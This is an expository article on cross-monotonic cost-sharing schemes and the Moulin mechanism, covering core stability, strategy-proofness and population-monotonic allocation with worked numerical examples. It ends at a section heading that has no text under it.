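# Cross-monotonic cost sharing: mechanisms that are both core-stable and strategy-proof

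## Sharing the cost of one service among people with private values

Cost sharing is the problem of dividing the cost of a shared service among the people who use it. Economists and computer scientists study it for water systems, telecommunication networks, roads and club facilities, where one installation can serve many people and the total cost depends on which people it serves. A planner who knew how much each person valued the service could focus on dividing the cost fairly. Usually the planner has to ask, and people who expect to pay according to their answers have a reason to understate how much they value it.

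In the 1990s, the economist Hervé Moulin described a family of rules that collect exactly the cost, leave no group of users better off on its own, and give neither individuals nor coalitions a reason to lie about how much they value the service. The rules work for a large class of costs, but they sometimes serve fewer people than would be efficient.

### Players, costs and payments

Suppose the residents of a neighbourhood, the *players*, are considering a shared internet connection. A *cost function* C gives the cost C(S) of serving each set S of players. Serving nobody costs nothing, and adding a player never lowers the total. Everyone knows C, which may depend on which players are served as well as how many. *Cost Sharing and Approximation Algorithms* (Schäfer, 2010) gives the example of a network in which each player wants a connection between two points, and C(S) is the price of the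 cheapest set of links that provides all the connections wanted by players in S. In that network, serving players 1, 3 and 4 costs 5, and adding player 2 raises the cost to 6.

Each player i also has a *value* v_i, the most that player would pay for the service, and only player i knows it. A player who gets the service and pays p_i has a net gain of v_i − p_i. A player who gets nothing and pays nothing has a net gain of zero. Economists call these preferences quasi-linear because a unit of money always counts as one unit of gain, however much the player has already paid.

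A *mechanism* asks every player for a report of their value. From the reports it determines the *served set*, meaning the players who receive the service, and what each player pays. Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, hold every mechanism to three requirements, and much of the later literature keeps them:

- No player receives money for taking part.
- No player pays more than their report, and a player who goes without the service pays nothing.
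- Every player has some report high enough to guarantee service, whatever the others report. This is *consumer sovereignty*.

Only consumer sovereignty rules out a mechanism that never serves or charges anyone. Such a mechanism covers its cost of zero exactly, and nobody can gain by lying about their value.

### An example with costs 3, 5 and 6

Moulin and Shenker use an example with three interchangeable players. Serving one of them costs 3, serving two costs 5, and serving all three costs 6.

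| Players served | Total cost | Cost added by the last player | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The added cost falls from 3 to 2 to 1, so the cost function is *submodular*, which means the extra cost of adding a given player never rises as the set already served grows. That is, C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S) ≥ C(T ∪ {i}) − C(T) whenever T contains S and player i is outside T. Network costs often have this property. If cable runs from a source along a fixed tree, and each branch costs the same however many people use it, a newcomer needs fewer new branches when more neighbours are already connected.

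A *cost-sharing scheme* ξ sets in advance the payment ξ(i, S) of each player i for every possible served set S. The scheme is *budget-balanced* if, for every S, the payments of the members of S add up to C(S). The last column of the table shows the equal split, which is a budget-balanced scheme.

Shares for a served set S are in the *core* if they cover C(S) and no subset T of S pays more in total than C(T), the cost of serving T alone. Immorlica and Sabharwal (2005), in *Cost Sharing Schemes*, interpret this condition as a guarantee that no subset has an incentive to break away. Equal shares of 2 are in the core, because a single player would pay 3 alone and a pair, which pays 4 in total, would pay 5. The shares must total 6 and no pair may pay more than 5, so each player must pay at least 1. The core therefore consists of all divisions of 6 in which each share is between 1 and 3. Shares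 of 4, 1 and 1 are outside it because the first player would pay only 3 alone.

The core is never empty when costs are submodular. We can find an allocation in the core by lining the players up in any order and charging each one the cost they add to those before them, here 3, 2 and 1. Each member of a subset T then pays at most what they would have added to the earlier members of T alone. Those additions sum to C(T), so the members of T together pay at most C(T) and can't save by breaking away. Economists call this property *core stability*. Papers abbreviate both core stability and consumer sovereignty, an unrelated property, to CS.

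### Leaving and lying

Some players may leave a sharing arrangement and buy the service for themselves, which the core conditions guard against. Players may also misreport their values to pay less, and a mechanism can satisfy the core conditions every time without preventing this.

One that does, for the costs 3, 5 and 6, serves the set with the greatest surplus, meaning the sum of its members' reports minus its cost. It splits the cost equally, except that nobody pays more than their report, and the others make up any difference in equal parts. The shares are always in the core. For instance, when all three get the service, each must have reported at least 1 and each pair at least 3 together, or a smaller set would have had a greater surplus. This keeps every share between 1 and 3.

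Now suppose each player's true value is 4. If all tell the truth, each pays 2. If player 1 reports 1.5 instead, serving all three still gives the greatest surplus (3.5, against 3 for serving only the other two). Player 1 then pays 1.5, saving 0.5 by lying, and the others pay 2.25 each. But if all three report 1.5 for the same reason, the reports total 4.5, no set of players covers its cost, and nobody is served, even though serving all three would cost 6 and be worth 12 to them.

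A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if reporting the true value is best for each player, whatever the others report. If two reports would both get a player the service at different prices, the player would always choose the one with the lower price, even if it were false. So in a strategy-proof mechanism, the price a player faces depends only on the others' reports. The player gets the service if their value is above that price and goes without if it is below.

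Strategy-proofness does not in turn secure the core, even when the costs are submodular and the mechanism collects them exactly. Take just two players, with a cost of 3 for one and 5 for both, and set the prices as follows:

- Player 1's price is 4 if player 2 reports at least 1, and 3 otherwise.
- Player 2's price is 1 if player 1 reports at least 4, and 3 otherwise.

Neither price depends on the player's own report, so nobody gains by lying alone. The payments also equal the cost in every case. If both players get the service, player 1 pays 4 and player 2 pays 1, and if only one does, that player pays 3. All three standing requirements hold. But whenever both get the service, player 1 pays 4, although serving player 1 alone would cost only 3, so player 1 would do better to leave.

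### Lies that players tell together

Strategy-proofness only prevents a player from gaining by lying alone. *Combinatorial Cost Sharing* (2017) gives the two standard definitions for coalitions. A mechanism is *weakly group-strategy-proof* if no coalition can misreport so that every member strictly gains. It is *group-strategy-proof* if no coalition can misreport so that at least one member gains and none loses. Group-strategy-proofness implies weak group-strategy-proofness, which implies strategy-proofness.

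The two-player mechanism is weakly group-strategy-proof but not group-strategy-proof. Let player 1's value be 6 and player 2's value exactly 1. Both get the service, and player 2, who pays 1, has a net gain of zero. If player 2 reports 0 instead, player 1's price falls from 4 to 3 and player 2's net gain is still zero. Player 1 gains and player 2 loses nothing, which violates group-strategy-proofness. The mechanism is still weakly group-strategy-proof because player 1 can get a lower price only when player 2 goes without the service, and player 2 cannot strictly gain from that.

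Player 2 has no reason of their own to lie, but a small side payment from player 1 would give them one. The weaker property is reasonable protection where players cannot pay each other or trade favours, but neighbours and business partners often can.

### Three goals that cannot hold together

So far, which players get the service has been secondary. A natural aim is to serve the *efficient* set, the one with the greatest total value minus cost. This aim causes problems, as we can see with just the costs 3, 5 and 6.

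If all three players report 4, serving all of them is efficient and gives a surplus of 12 − 6 = 6. Serving players 2 and 3 costs 5, and adding player 1 costs 1 more. With the other two reports held at 4, efficiency therefore requires serving player 1 if their value is above 1 and not if it is below. Strategy-proofness requires player 1 to pay this threshold when served, so player 1 pays 1. By the same reasoning, players 2 and 3 also pay 1 each. The mechanism collects 3 towards a cost of 6, and someone outside the group has to cover the remaining 3.

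This argument relies on the rule that players without the service pay nothing. Even without that rule, no strategy-proof mechanism can always choose the efficient set and collect exactly its cost. The literature usually credits this general theorem to Green, Kohlberg and Laffont (1976), in *Partial Equilibrium Approach to the Free-Rider Problem*. They consider a public project that costs nothing and that some people want and others oppose. They observe that the payments that make truth-telling optimal cannot sum to zero for all values, and refer to a companion paper by Green and Laffont for the proof. Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009), in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, also credit Roberts and stress that the conflict arises even in very simple cost-sharing problems.

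In the setting of Green and colleagues the imbalance can be a surplus, and returning it to the group can give people a reason to lie. In one of their examples, three people value the project at 1, −4 and 2. The total is −1, so the project does not go ahead. Without the second person it would have, since the other two values sum to 3, and the mechanism charges the second person 3 for changing the decision. If the group shares that money equally, each person gets 1 back. The first person can then gain by reporting 1.5 instead of 1, because the project still fails, the second person's charge rises to 3.5, and everyone's refund rises to about 1.17. Green and colleagues also show that the problem fades in large groups. Under their assumptions about how values vary, the expected total of such charges grows only with the square root of the number of people, so the amount per person shrinks towards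 zero.

Some cost functions avoid the deficit. For example, if each player's cost is the same whoever else gets the service, the planner can charge each player that cost. Mackenzie and Trudeau (2023) showed in *On Groves mechanisms for costly inclusion* that an efficient, strategy-proof mechanism can cover its costs from voluntary payments if and only if, for every group that can be served, the amounts that each member adds to the cost of serving the others sum to at least the cost of serving the whole group. (Every smaller group that remains when one member drops out must also be possible to serve.) The running example fails this condition because each of the three players adds 1 to the cost of serving the other two, for a total of 3, but serving all three costs 6. Submodular costs always fail it unless they are additive, so the deficit problem is worst where sharing saves the most.

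A strategy-proof mechanism cannot guarantee both efficiency and full cost recovery, and Moulin and Shenker argue that the choice between them depends on who backs the project. A public authority charged with maximising total welfare can absorb a deficit and may prefer efficiency. Residents who pay for a local network of bicycle trails themselves cannot, so they need to cover the cost to have the trails at all.

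Giving up efficiency also brings better protection against coalitions. Suppose the true values are 4, 1.2 and 1.2. The efficient mechanism serves only player 1, who pays 3. If players 2 and 3 both report 4, all three get the service at a price of 1 each. Players 2 and 3 gain 0.2 each, player 1 gains 2, and whoever covers the deficit loses 3. The efficient mechanism is therefore not even weakly group-strategy-proof, although it is strategy-proof. Players 2 and 3 need to trust each other, because if only one of them reports 4, that player pays 1.8 for a service they value at 1.2.

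### The founding papers

Research on mechanisms that give up efficiency grew out of a related problem in which people choose how much to consume. In *Serial Cost Sharing*, Moulin and Shenker (1992) proposed that the person with the smallest demand among n people should pay 1/n of what it would cost if everyone demanded that amount. That person's bill does not depend on how much more the others want. The others pay the same amount plus a share of the further cost, calculated in the same way for each next-larger demand in turn.

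Moulin then turned to services that come in whole units, including the case where each player either gets the service or does not. *Incremental Cost Sharing* first circulated as a Duke University working paper (Moulin 1995), and its 1996 version contains the theorem that Moulin and Shenker use in their own working paper of that year. The journal versions are *Incremental cost sharing* (Moulin 1999) and *Strategyproof sharing of submodular costs* (Moulin and Shenker 2001).

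The theorem concerns mechanisms that offer each player a share of the cost, drop those who decline, and make new offers to the rest until everyone left accepts. Such a mechanism is group-strategy-proof if the cost-sharing scheme that sets the offers is budget-balanced and no player's share rises when others join. The two-player mechanism above violates the second condition, because player 1 pays 3 alone but 4 when player 2 joins.

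## Cross-monotonic cost shares and why they lie in the core

A cost-sharing scheme ξ is *cross-monotonic* if no player's share rises when the served set grows. In symbols,

ξ(i, S) ≥ ξ(i, T) for every player i in S and every set T that contains S.

Under cross-monotonic cost sharing, a newcomer never raises anyone else's share. For example, if serving one, two or three people costs 3, 5 or 6, an equal split has this property because each share falls from 3 to 2.5 to 2 as the group grows. Tazari notes in the survey *Cross-Monotonic Cost-Sharing Schemes for Combinatorial Optimization Games* that members of such a group have a reason to recruit others.

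Equal splits are not always cross-monotonic. Suppose that serving player 1 alone costs 3, and that player 2 lives so far away that serving both costs 9. An equal split raises player 1's share from 3 to 4.5 when player 2 joins. Player 1 would rather leave and pay 3, so the equal split is also outside the core. The two failures are connected, because a budget-balanced scheme that ever charges a group more than the cost of serving that group alone cannot be cross-monotonic.

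### Why the shares lie in the core

Take a scheme that is both budget-balanced and cross-monotonic. Let S be the served set and T any subset of it. Then

- Σ_{i∈T} ξ(i, S) ≤ Σ_{i∈T} ξ(i, T), because no member of T pays more in S than in T, and
- Σ_{i∈T} ξ(i, T) = C(T), because the scheme collects exactly the cost of T.

So the members of T pay at most C(T) in total and cannot save by breaking away. The shares also add up to C(S), so they are in the core. This holds for every served set S, which is useful because the planner does not know in advance who will accept the service.

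The proof also gives limits on what each player can pay. If T contains only player i, then i pays at most C({i}). If T is everyone in S except i, the others together pay at most C(S \ {i}), so i pays at least C(S) − C(S \ {i}), the cost that i adds by joining last. The planner has some freedom within these limits, but would have none with an efficient strategy-proof mechanism, because Moulin and Shenker proved that, under their standing requirements, efficiency fixes every player's net gain.

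Most of the argument still holds if the scheme collects less than the full cost. A scheme *recovers a fraction α* of the cost if, for every S, the shares add up to at least α·C(S) and at most C(S). The equality in the second line of the proof then becomes "at most". No group pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone, but someone else has to pay any cost the shares don't cover.

### Core shares that are not cross-monotonic

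A rule can choose core shares for every served set and still fail to be cross-monotonic. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga (2013), in *Characterization of monotonic rules in minimum cost spanning tree problems*, construct such a rule for a network. In their example, linking a player directly to the source costs 9 and linking two players to each other costs 5, so serving one player costs 9, two cost 14 and three cost 19. The rule charges one player 9 and everyone else 5. The player charged 9 is the lowest-numbered if the number served is even and the highest-numbered if it is odd. All these shares are in the core, but player 3 pays 5 when served with player 1 and 9 once player 2 joins them.

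The planner can repair this rule by using the same order for every group. For some other costs, no budget-balanced scheme is cross-monotonic. The simplest case, from Immorlica and Sabharwal, has three players. Serving any one or two of them costs 1, and serving all three costs 2, as if they needed taxis that each cost 1 and hold two people. In the core, each pair would pay at most 1. Adding up the three pairs counts every player twice, so all three would pay at most 3/2 in total, less than the cost of 2. The core is therefore empty, which rules out a budget-balanced cross-monotonic scheme because its shares would always be in the core. Charging 1 to a player alone and 1/2 each to two or three players is cross-monotonic and collects 3/2 from all three, the most that the limits on pairs allow.

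With four players, a cross-monotonic scheme can be impossible even when every subset has core shares. Sprumont (1990), in *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*, found the standard example, restated here in terms of cars. Players a1, a2, b1 and b2 need to travel. Each car costs 1 and has one seat for an a and one for a b, so the cost of a group is the number of a's or the number of b's, whichever is larger.

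| Served set | Cost | Shares in the core |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 1 | 1 |
| Both a's, or both b's | 2 | 1 each |
| One a and one b | 1 | Any split of 1 |
| Two a's and one b | 2 | 1 for each a, 0 for the b |
| One a and two b's | 2 | 0 for the a, 1 for each b |
| All four | 2 | For example, 1/2 each |

For each set of three players, the core contains only one division of the cost. In the set of a1, a2 and b1, players a1 and b1 could share a car for 1, so together they pay at most 1, and a2 pays at least the remaining 1. Since a2 could also travel alone for 1, a2 pays exactly 1. By the same reasoning, a1 pays 1, which leaves nothing for b1 to pay.

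If a budget-balanced cross-monotonic scheme existed, its shares would be in the core for every served set. So b1 would pay 0 when travelling with a1 and a2, and would still pay 0 when b2 joined. Each of the other three players is also the only member of their side in some group of three, so by the same argument all four would pay 0 when they travel together. But the two cars cost 2, so the scheme would not be budget-balanced.

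b1 has more bargaining power when two a's want the seat beside b1, and less once b2 arrives. For the group of four, the only core division that charges b1 nothing also charges b2 nothing and each a 1. But a1 pays nothing when travelling with just b1 and b2, so a1's share would rise when a2 joins, which cross-monotonicity forbids.

Cross-monotonic shares can still recover part of the cost. One scheme charges 1 to anyone who travels alone or only with their own side, and 1/2 to everyone else. Four players then pay the whole cost of 2, and three players pay 3/2 towards the same cost. No cross-monotonic scheme collects more than 3/2 from every group of three, so the largest fraction of the cost that can be guaranteed is 3/4, the same as in the taxi example. In larger problems the recoverable fraction can be much smaller.

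### Dividing a submodular cost

When costs are submodular, the planner can choose among many cross-monotonic schemes. One example is the airport runway problem, which Sonmez (1993), in *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems*, credits to Littlechild and Owen. Several airlines share a runway that must be long enough for their largest aircraft. Suppose that airline 1 alone would need a runway costing 3, airline 2 one costing 9 and airline 3 one costing 13. Airlines 1 and 2 together then cost 9, and any group that includes airline 3 costs 13. An airline that joins a group adds only the cost of the extra length it needs, which never increases as the group grows, so the cost function is submodular.

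*Incremental shares* apply to every served set the method that gave the core shares 3, 2 and 1 for the costs 3, 5 and 6, always with the players in the same order. If the members of S are i_1, …, i_k in that order, the formula is

ξ(i_j, S) = C({i_1, …, i_j}) − C({i_1, …, i_{j−1}}).

These shares add up to C(S). They are also cross-monotonic. If a newcomer stands behind a player in the order, that player's share does not change. If the newcomer stands ahead, the player now joins a larger set, and by submodularity the cost the player adds cannot rise.

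In the order 1, 2, 3, the airlines pay 3, 6 and 4. In the order 3, 2, 1, airline 3 pays the full 13 and the others pay nothing. Joining later is therefore an advantage, and Moulin and Shenker use it to favor members with stronger claims, for instance because they joined the group earlier or helped to develop the service. If the claims form a strict ranking, the player with the strongest claim should pay as little as possible. Under any budget-balanced cross-monotonic scheme, that minimum is the cost the player adds by joining last. The player with the next strongest claim then pays the least that remains possible, and so on. The ranking therefore determines the whole scheme, in which players join in order from the weakest claim to the strongest and each pays the cost they add.

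A group that wants to treat its members alike can average over all the orders. Lloyd Shapley's solution, the *Shapley value*, charges each player the average of their incremental shares:

| Order | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Average | 1 | 4 | 8 |

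These averages have a simple meaning on a runway. All three airlines use the first stretch, which costs 3, and pay 1 each for it. Airlines 2 and 3 split the next stretch, which costs 6. Airline 3 pays the last 4 alone. In general, the formula is

ξ(i, S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S∖{i}} [|T|! (|S| − |T| − 1)! / |S|!] · [C(T ∪ {i}) − C(T)],

where |T| is the number of players in T, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of T come before i. The Shapley value is cross-monotonic for submodular costs because it averages shares that never rise. Moulin and Shenker also give an argument for it based on the welfare that a mechanism may lose.

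The *egalitarian solution* of Bhaskar Dutta and Debraj Ray makes the shares as equal as the core allows. For submodular costs, we find the group with the lowest average cost and charge each member that average. We then repeat this for the remaining players, counting only the cost they add. On the runway, airline 1 alone has an average cost of 3, which is lower than that of any other group, so it pays 3. Airlines 2 and 3 together add 10 and pay 5 each, because this average is lower than the 6 that airline 2 would add alone.

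The following formula shows why these shares never rise. The egalitarian share of player i in S is the minimum, over all groups T within S that contain i, of

max_{R ⊆ T∖{i}} [C(T) − C(R)] / (|T| − |R|).

When S grows, the minimum is taken over more groups and the values for the old groups do not change, so the minimum can only stay the same or fall. A formula in *Population monotonic solutions on convex games* (2000) leads to the same conclusion. In *Population monotonicity and egalitarianism*, Dietzenbacher and Dogan identify the largest class of problems in which a population-monotonic rule can always choose core shares that no single transfer from a richer to a poorer player could improve. This class includes some cost functions that are not submodular.

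The three schemes charge the airlines as follows for each served set:

| Served set | Cost | Incremental (order 1, 2, 3) | Shapley value | Egalitarian solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 3, 6 | 1.5, 7.5 | 3, 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 13 | 3, 10 | 1.5, 11.5 | 3, 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 13 | 9, 4 | 4.5, 8.5 | 6.5, 6.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 13 | 3, 6, 4 | 1, 4, 8 | 3, 5, 5 |

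A planner can also mix schemes, because a weighted average of cross-monotonic schemes is cross-monotonic.

Some well-known rules choose core shares but are not cross-monotonic. One is the *nucleolus*, which compares what each subset pays with its cost of standing alone. It makes the smallest of these savings as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. If each player would pay 4 alone, Sonmez's submodular example with four players amounts to a cost of 7 for any pair, 7 for players 2, 3 and 4 together, and 10 for any other group of three or for all four. When only players 1, 2 and 3 take part, they are interchangeable and pay 10/3 each. When player 4 joins, the total stays at 10, but player 1's share rises to 3.5. This is because players 2, 3 and 4 can now get the service for 7 without player 1, and the nucleolus gives them part of that advantage.

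Sonmez also proved that the nucleolus is cross-monotonic for runways. A simpler rule from American river-basin planning is not cross-monotonic even for runways. It charges each player the cost they add by joining last and splits the rest equally. Suppose that the runways for three airlines would cost 4, 9 and 10. Airlines 1 and 3 on their own pay 2 and 8, but when airline 2 joins, the shares become 3, 3 and 4. Airline 1 pays 1 more, although airline 2 adds nothing to the total cost.

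### Population-monotonic schemes

The idea behind cross-monotonicity is older than its use in cost sharing. According to Sonmez, William Thomson introduced *population monotonicity* in 1983 for bargaining problems in which people divide a fixed supply. When more people arrive, everyone already present should bear part of the loss. Sprumont studied groups in which newcomers bring new opportunities, so everyone already present should gain, or at least not lose. His *population monotonic allocation scheme* divides what each possible group can achieve so that no member's payoff falls when the group grows. Moretti (2023), in *On the existence of population monotonic allocation schemes*, describes the purpose as dynamic stability, meaning that once a group has agreed on a division, no member wants to form a smaller group.

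Sprumont's results concern gains, but we can translate them into costs. The saving of a group S is

v(S) = Σ_{i∈S} C({i}) − C(S).

A player who pays ξ(i, S) saves C({i}) − ξ(i, S), so the saving never falls as S grows exactly when the share never rises. Moretti notes that a cost function has a scheme of such shares exactly when its savings game has a scheme of such savings.

Sprumont showed that a savings function v has a scheme exactly when it is a sum of functions that each never fall as the group grows and each have a *veto player*, without whom the function is zero. If v is such a sum, giving each function's whole value to its veto player produces a scheme, because no player's payoff falls as the group grows. Conversely, if a scheme exists, let v_i(S) be player i's saving in S, or zero when i is not in S. Each v_i never falls as the group grows and has i as its veto player, and together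 they add up to v.

In the car example without b2, players a1 and a2 save nothing unless b1 joins them, so b1 is a veto player and can take the whole saving. Player b1 pays 1 alone and 0 with others, while a1 and a2 always pay 1 each. This scheme is budget-balanced and cross-monotonic, but the costs are not submodular, because adding a2 to b1 costs nothing and adding a2 to a1 and b1 costs 1. Submodularity is therefore not necessary for such a scheme to exist, although it is sufficient.

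Another of Sprumont's results, which Solymosi (2022) lists in *Assignment games with population monotonic allocation schemes*, also covers this case. If there are only three players and every subset has core shares, then every core division for the full group belongs to some cross-monotonic scheme. The car example is therefore as small as possible, since any example of its kind needs at least four players.

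Sprumont proved that, for submodular costs with any number of players, every core division extends to a cross-monotonic scheme. This holds because every such division is a weighted average of incremental divisions, and the planner can use the same weights for every smaller group. On the runway, the egalitarian division 3, 5, 5 is 5/6 of the division for the order 1, 2, 3 plus 1/6 of the division for the order 1, 3, 2. If only airlines 2 and 3 are served, they pay 7.5 and 5.5 under these weights, but 6.5 each under the egalitarian solution. Two different cross-monotonic schemes can therefore agree on the full group.

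A veto player guarantees that some scheme exists, but not that every core division belongs to one. Solymosi gives an example in which players 1 and 2 save 2 together, players 1 and 3 save 3, players 1 and 4 save 4, players 1, 3 and 4 save 5, and all four save 8. Adding player 2 to players 1 and 3, or to players 1 and 4, does not change the savings. One scheme gives player 1 all the savings in every group. However, the core division that gives the four players 1, 2, 2 and 3 belongs to no scheme. It gives players 1 and 3 a total of 3, which is what they save as a pair, so they must also receive 1 and 2 in the pair. Likewise, players 1 and 4 must receive 1 and 3 as a pair. Players 1, 3 and 4 would then have to receive at least 1, 2 and 3 when they cooperate, a total of 6, but they save only 5.

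In an *assignment game*, buyers and sellers gain by trading in pairs. Sprumont proved that no population monotonic scheme exists if there are at least two buyers and two sellers, and every buyer could gain by trading with every seller. The car example is the smallest such case, with the a's as buyers, the b's as sellers and a gain of 1 for each pair that shares a car. Solymosi proved that in any assignment game, either every core division belongs to a population monotonic scheme or none does.

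Norde and Reijnierse (1999), in *A dual description of the class of games*, derived a set of inequalities that test whether a scheme exists. For four players i, j, k and l, one of them is

v(ijk) + v(jkl) ≥ v(ij) + v(jk) + v(kl).

The inequality can be read as a change of work schedule. Suppose each of the three pairs on the right works together for an hour, so that players i and l work one hour each and j and k work two. The two groups on the left give everyone the same hours but in larger groups, and if a scheme exists, this cannot reduce the total saving. In the car example, with a1, b1, a2 and b2 as i, j, k and l, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3, so the inequality fails, which is enough to rule out a scheme.

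*Population Lorenz-monotonic allocation schemes for TU-games* (Izquierdo Aznar, Montes and Rafels, 2024) proposes a weaker condition that the car example can meet. When a group grows, the smallest payoff among its old members must not fall, nor may the sum of the two smallest, and so on up to the sum of all their payoffs. When b2 joins a1, a2 and b1, the savings of those three can change from 0, 0 and 1 to 1/2 each, which satisfies the condition even though b1's share of the cost rises from 0 to 1/2.

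## The Moulin mechanism and why lying does not pay

A cross-monotonic scheme fixes what each player would pay in every possible served set, but it does not determine which set should get the service. That depends on the players' values, which only they know. The *Moulin mechanism* uses the shares as price offers and lets the answers determine the set:

1. Collect a report from each player, and let S be the set of all players.
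2. Offer the service to each player i in S at the price ξ(i, S).
3. If every player in S accepts, stop. The players in S get the service and pay those prices.
4. Otherwise, remove the players who decline from S and go back to step 2.

The players report only once, and the mechanism computes the rounds from their reports. It counts a player as accepting an offer if the player's report is at least the price.

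Suppose the costs are 3, 5 and 6 with equal shares, and the players truthfully report values of 4, 1.2 and 1.2. The first price is 2, which player 1 accepts and players 2 and 3 decline. Player 1 is now alone and faces the full cost of 3, which is still below 4, so it gets the service with a net gain of 1.

One player's refusal can lead to another's by raising the price. If player 2's value is 2.2 instead of 1.2, player 2 accepts the first price of 2 and only player 3 declines. The price for the other two then rises to 2.5, player 2 declines, and player 1 again pays 3.

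The choice of cost-sharing scheme can decide whether anyone gets the service. Zhang, Uhan and colleagues give an example in *Moulin Mechanism Design for Freight Consolidation*, where three suppliers could share a truck that costs $1,000. Suppliers 1 and 2 each ship 1,000 cubic feet, and supplier 3 ships 8,000. Sharing the truck is worth $157, $157 and $785 to them. If they pay in proportion to volume, the first prices offered are $100, $100 and $800. Supplier 3 declines, which raises the price for the other two to $200 each, so they decline too. Nobody shares the truck, although sharing it would have saved $99 in total. If the scheme counts only the first 5,000 cubic feet of any supplier's shipment, the prices are about $143, $143 and $714, and all three accept.

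Every round except the last removes at least one player, so n players need at most n rounds. The planner therefore needs to calculate shares for at most n of the 2ⁿ − 1 sets that could form.

The mechanism also meets the three standing requirements. Shares are never negative, so no player receives money. Nobody pays more than their report. A player i who reports at least ξ(i, {i}), the price of being served alone, is always served, because cross-monotonicity ensures that serving others as well never raises i's price. In the running example, a report of 3 is enough.

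### Why the order of removal does not matter

As the set S shrinks, cross-monotonicity ensures that the price offered to each remaining player never falls. Roughgarden and Sundararajan compare the process to an ascending auction. A player who declines one offer would also decline every later one, so there is no need to invite anyone back.

Moulin and Shenker remove everyone who declines in a round at once, while Roughgarden and Sundararajan remove one player per round. Both versions end with the same set of players. With the values 4, 1.2 and 1.2, for example, the mechanism could remove only player 2 after the first round. Players 1 and 3 would then face a price of 2.5, player 3 would decline, and player 1 would pay 3 as before.

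To see why this holds in general, call a set *acceptable* if each member's report is at least their share in that set. The union of two acceptable sets is also acceptable, because nobody pays more in the union than in the smaller set they came from. So there is a largest acceptable set A, which contains all the others.

The mechanism never removes a member of A. While S contains A, each member i of A faces a price of ξ(i, S) ≤ ξ(i, A), which is at most i's report, so i accepts. When the rounds end, the remaining set contains A and is acceptable, so it must be A, the largest acceptable set. Schoppmann (2009), in *Collusion-Resistant Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, defines a Moulin mechanism as one that serves this set.

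Starting the rounds with everyone matters because the underlying game can have more than one equilibrium. In the game Moulin and Shenker consider, each player decides whether to request the service, and those who request it share the cost according to ξ. Suppose that serving one, two or three players costs 3, 5 or 6, and that each player's value is 2.2. If all three request the service, each pays 2 and nobody wants to withdraw. If nobody requests it, nobody wants to be the first, because that player would pay 3. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the players prefer the first. Moulin and Shenker showed that starting with everyone and removing players always leads to the equilibrium that is best for all of them.

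### Why no player gains by lying alone

If the other players' reports are fixed and player i reports a value so high that i never declines, the rounds end with some price p for i. Since prices never fall, p is also the highest price i faces in any round.

Now let player i report something else. If the report is at least p, i accepts every offer, the rounds unfold as before, and i pays p. If the report is below p, i declines an offer and goes without the service. Player i therefore faces a fixed price that depends only on the others' reports, and a truthful report gets i the service exactly when it is worth at least that price to i. With the values 4, 1.2 and 1.2, the price is 3 for player 1 and 2.5 for player 2, who could get the service by reporting 4 but would pay 2.5 for something worth 1.2.

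### Why coalitions do not gain either

A coalition can lower its members' prices only if players who would have dropped out overstate their values and stay in. Understating a value can only remove players, which never lowers anyone's price. Players who already get the service change nothing by raising their reports, because they accept every offer anyway. When several players overstate their values to stay in, the one who would have dropped out first ends up paying more than their value. That player would have refused a price offered when everyone in the final set was still taking part, and their price cannot be lower with fewer players.

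Moulin and Shenker prove this formally. Let S be the set of players served when everyone tells the truth. Suppose that a coalition misreports, that the served set becomes S′, and that at least one member of the coalition gains and none loses. Let U be the union of S and S′, and consider the case where everyone in U is served and each player i pays ξ(i, U).

1. Each coalition member would do at least as well in U as after the lie. Members of S′ pay no more in U, by cross-monotonicity. A member in S but not in S′ gains nothing after the lie. Since the lie did not hurt this player, they gained nothing under the truth either, so their value equals their share in S. Cross-monotonicity makes their share in U no higher, so their net gain there is at least zero. Members in neither set have a net gain of zero in both cases.
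2. By assumption, the lie leaves every coalition member at least as well off as the truth, and at least one better off. By step 1, the same is true of U compared with S.
3. Players outside the coalition would also do at least as well in U as in S. Those in S pay no more in U, again by cross-monotonicity. Those in S′ but not in S reported truthfully and accepted their share in S′, so their value is at least that share. By cross-monotonicity, it is also at least their share in U. Those in neither set have a net gain of zero in both cases.
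4. It follows that everyone in U would accept their share in U. By step 2, at least one player is better off in U than in S, so U is larger than S. The truthful rounds must therefore have removed some members of U. Let j be the first of them (or one of the first, if several left together), and let R be the set of players who remained just before that round's removals. R still contained all of U. Player j declined, so j's value was below ξ(j, R), which by cross-monotonicity is at most ξ(j, U). So j would not accept in U, which is a contradiction.

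Schoppmann's definition allows a shorter proof. If a lie hurts nobody in the coalition, then everyone in S′ has a true value at least as high as their share in S′, so S′ is acceptable at the true values. The truthful outcome S is the largest acceptable set and therefore contains S′. Every member of S′ pays no more in S than in S′, so nobody gained from the lie.

Step 4 also depends on how the mechanism treats ties. A player declines only when their value is strictly below the price. Suppose the mechanism also removed players whose report equalled the price. If the values are 4, 4 and 2, player 3 would drop out at the first price of 2, and the other two would pay 2.5 each. If player 3 reported 2.1 instead, all three would pay 2. Player 3's net gain would still be zero, but the others would save 0.5 each. This version is strategy-proof but not group-strategy-proof. Pountourakis and Vidali (2010)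 explain in *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing* that a mechanism can usually break ties in any way when only individual lies matter, but when group lies matter too, an indifferent player may lie to help the others.

Group-strategy-proofness does not protect against players who pay each other to lie. If the values are 4, 4 and 1.9, player 3 declines the first price of 2, and the others pay 2.5 each. If player 3 instead reports 2, all three pay 2. Player 3 loses 0.1, but the others save 0.5 each and could compensate player 3. The players would have to trust each other to make that payment.

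### What goes wrong when shares can rise

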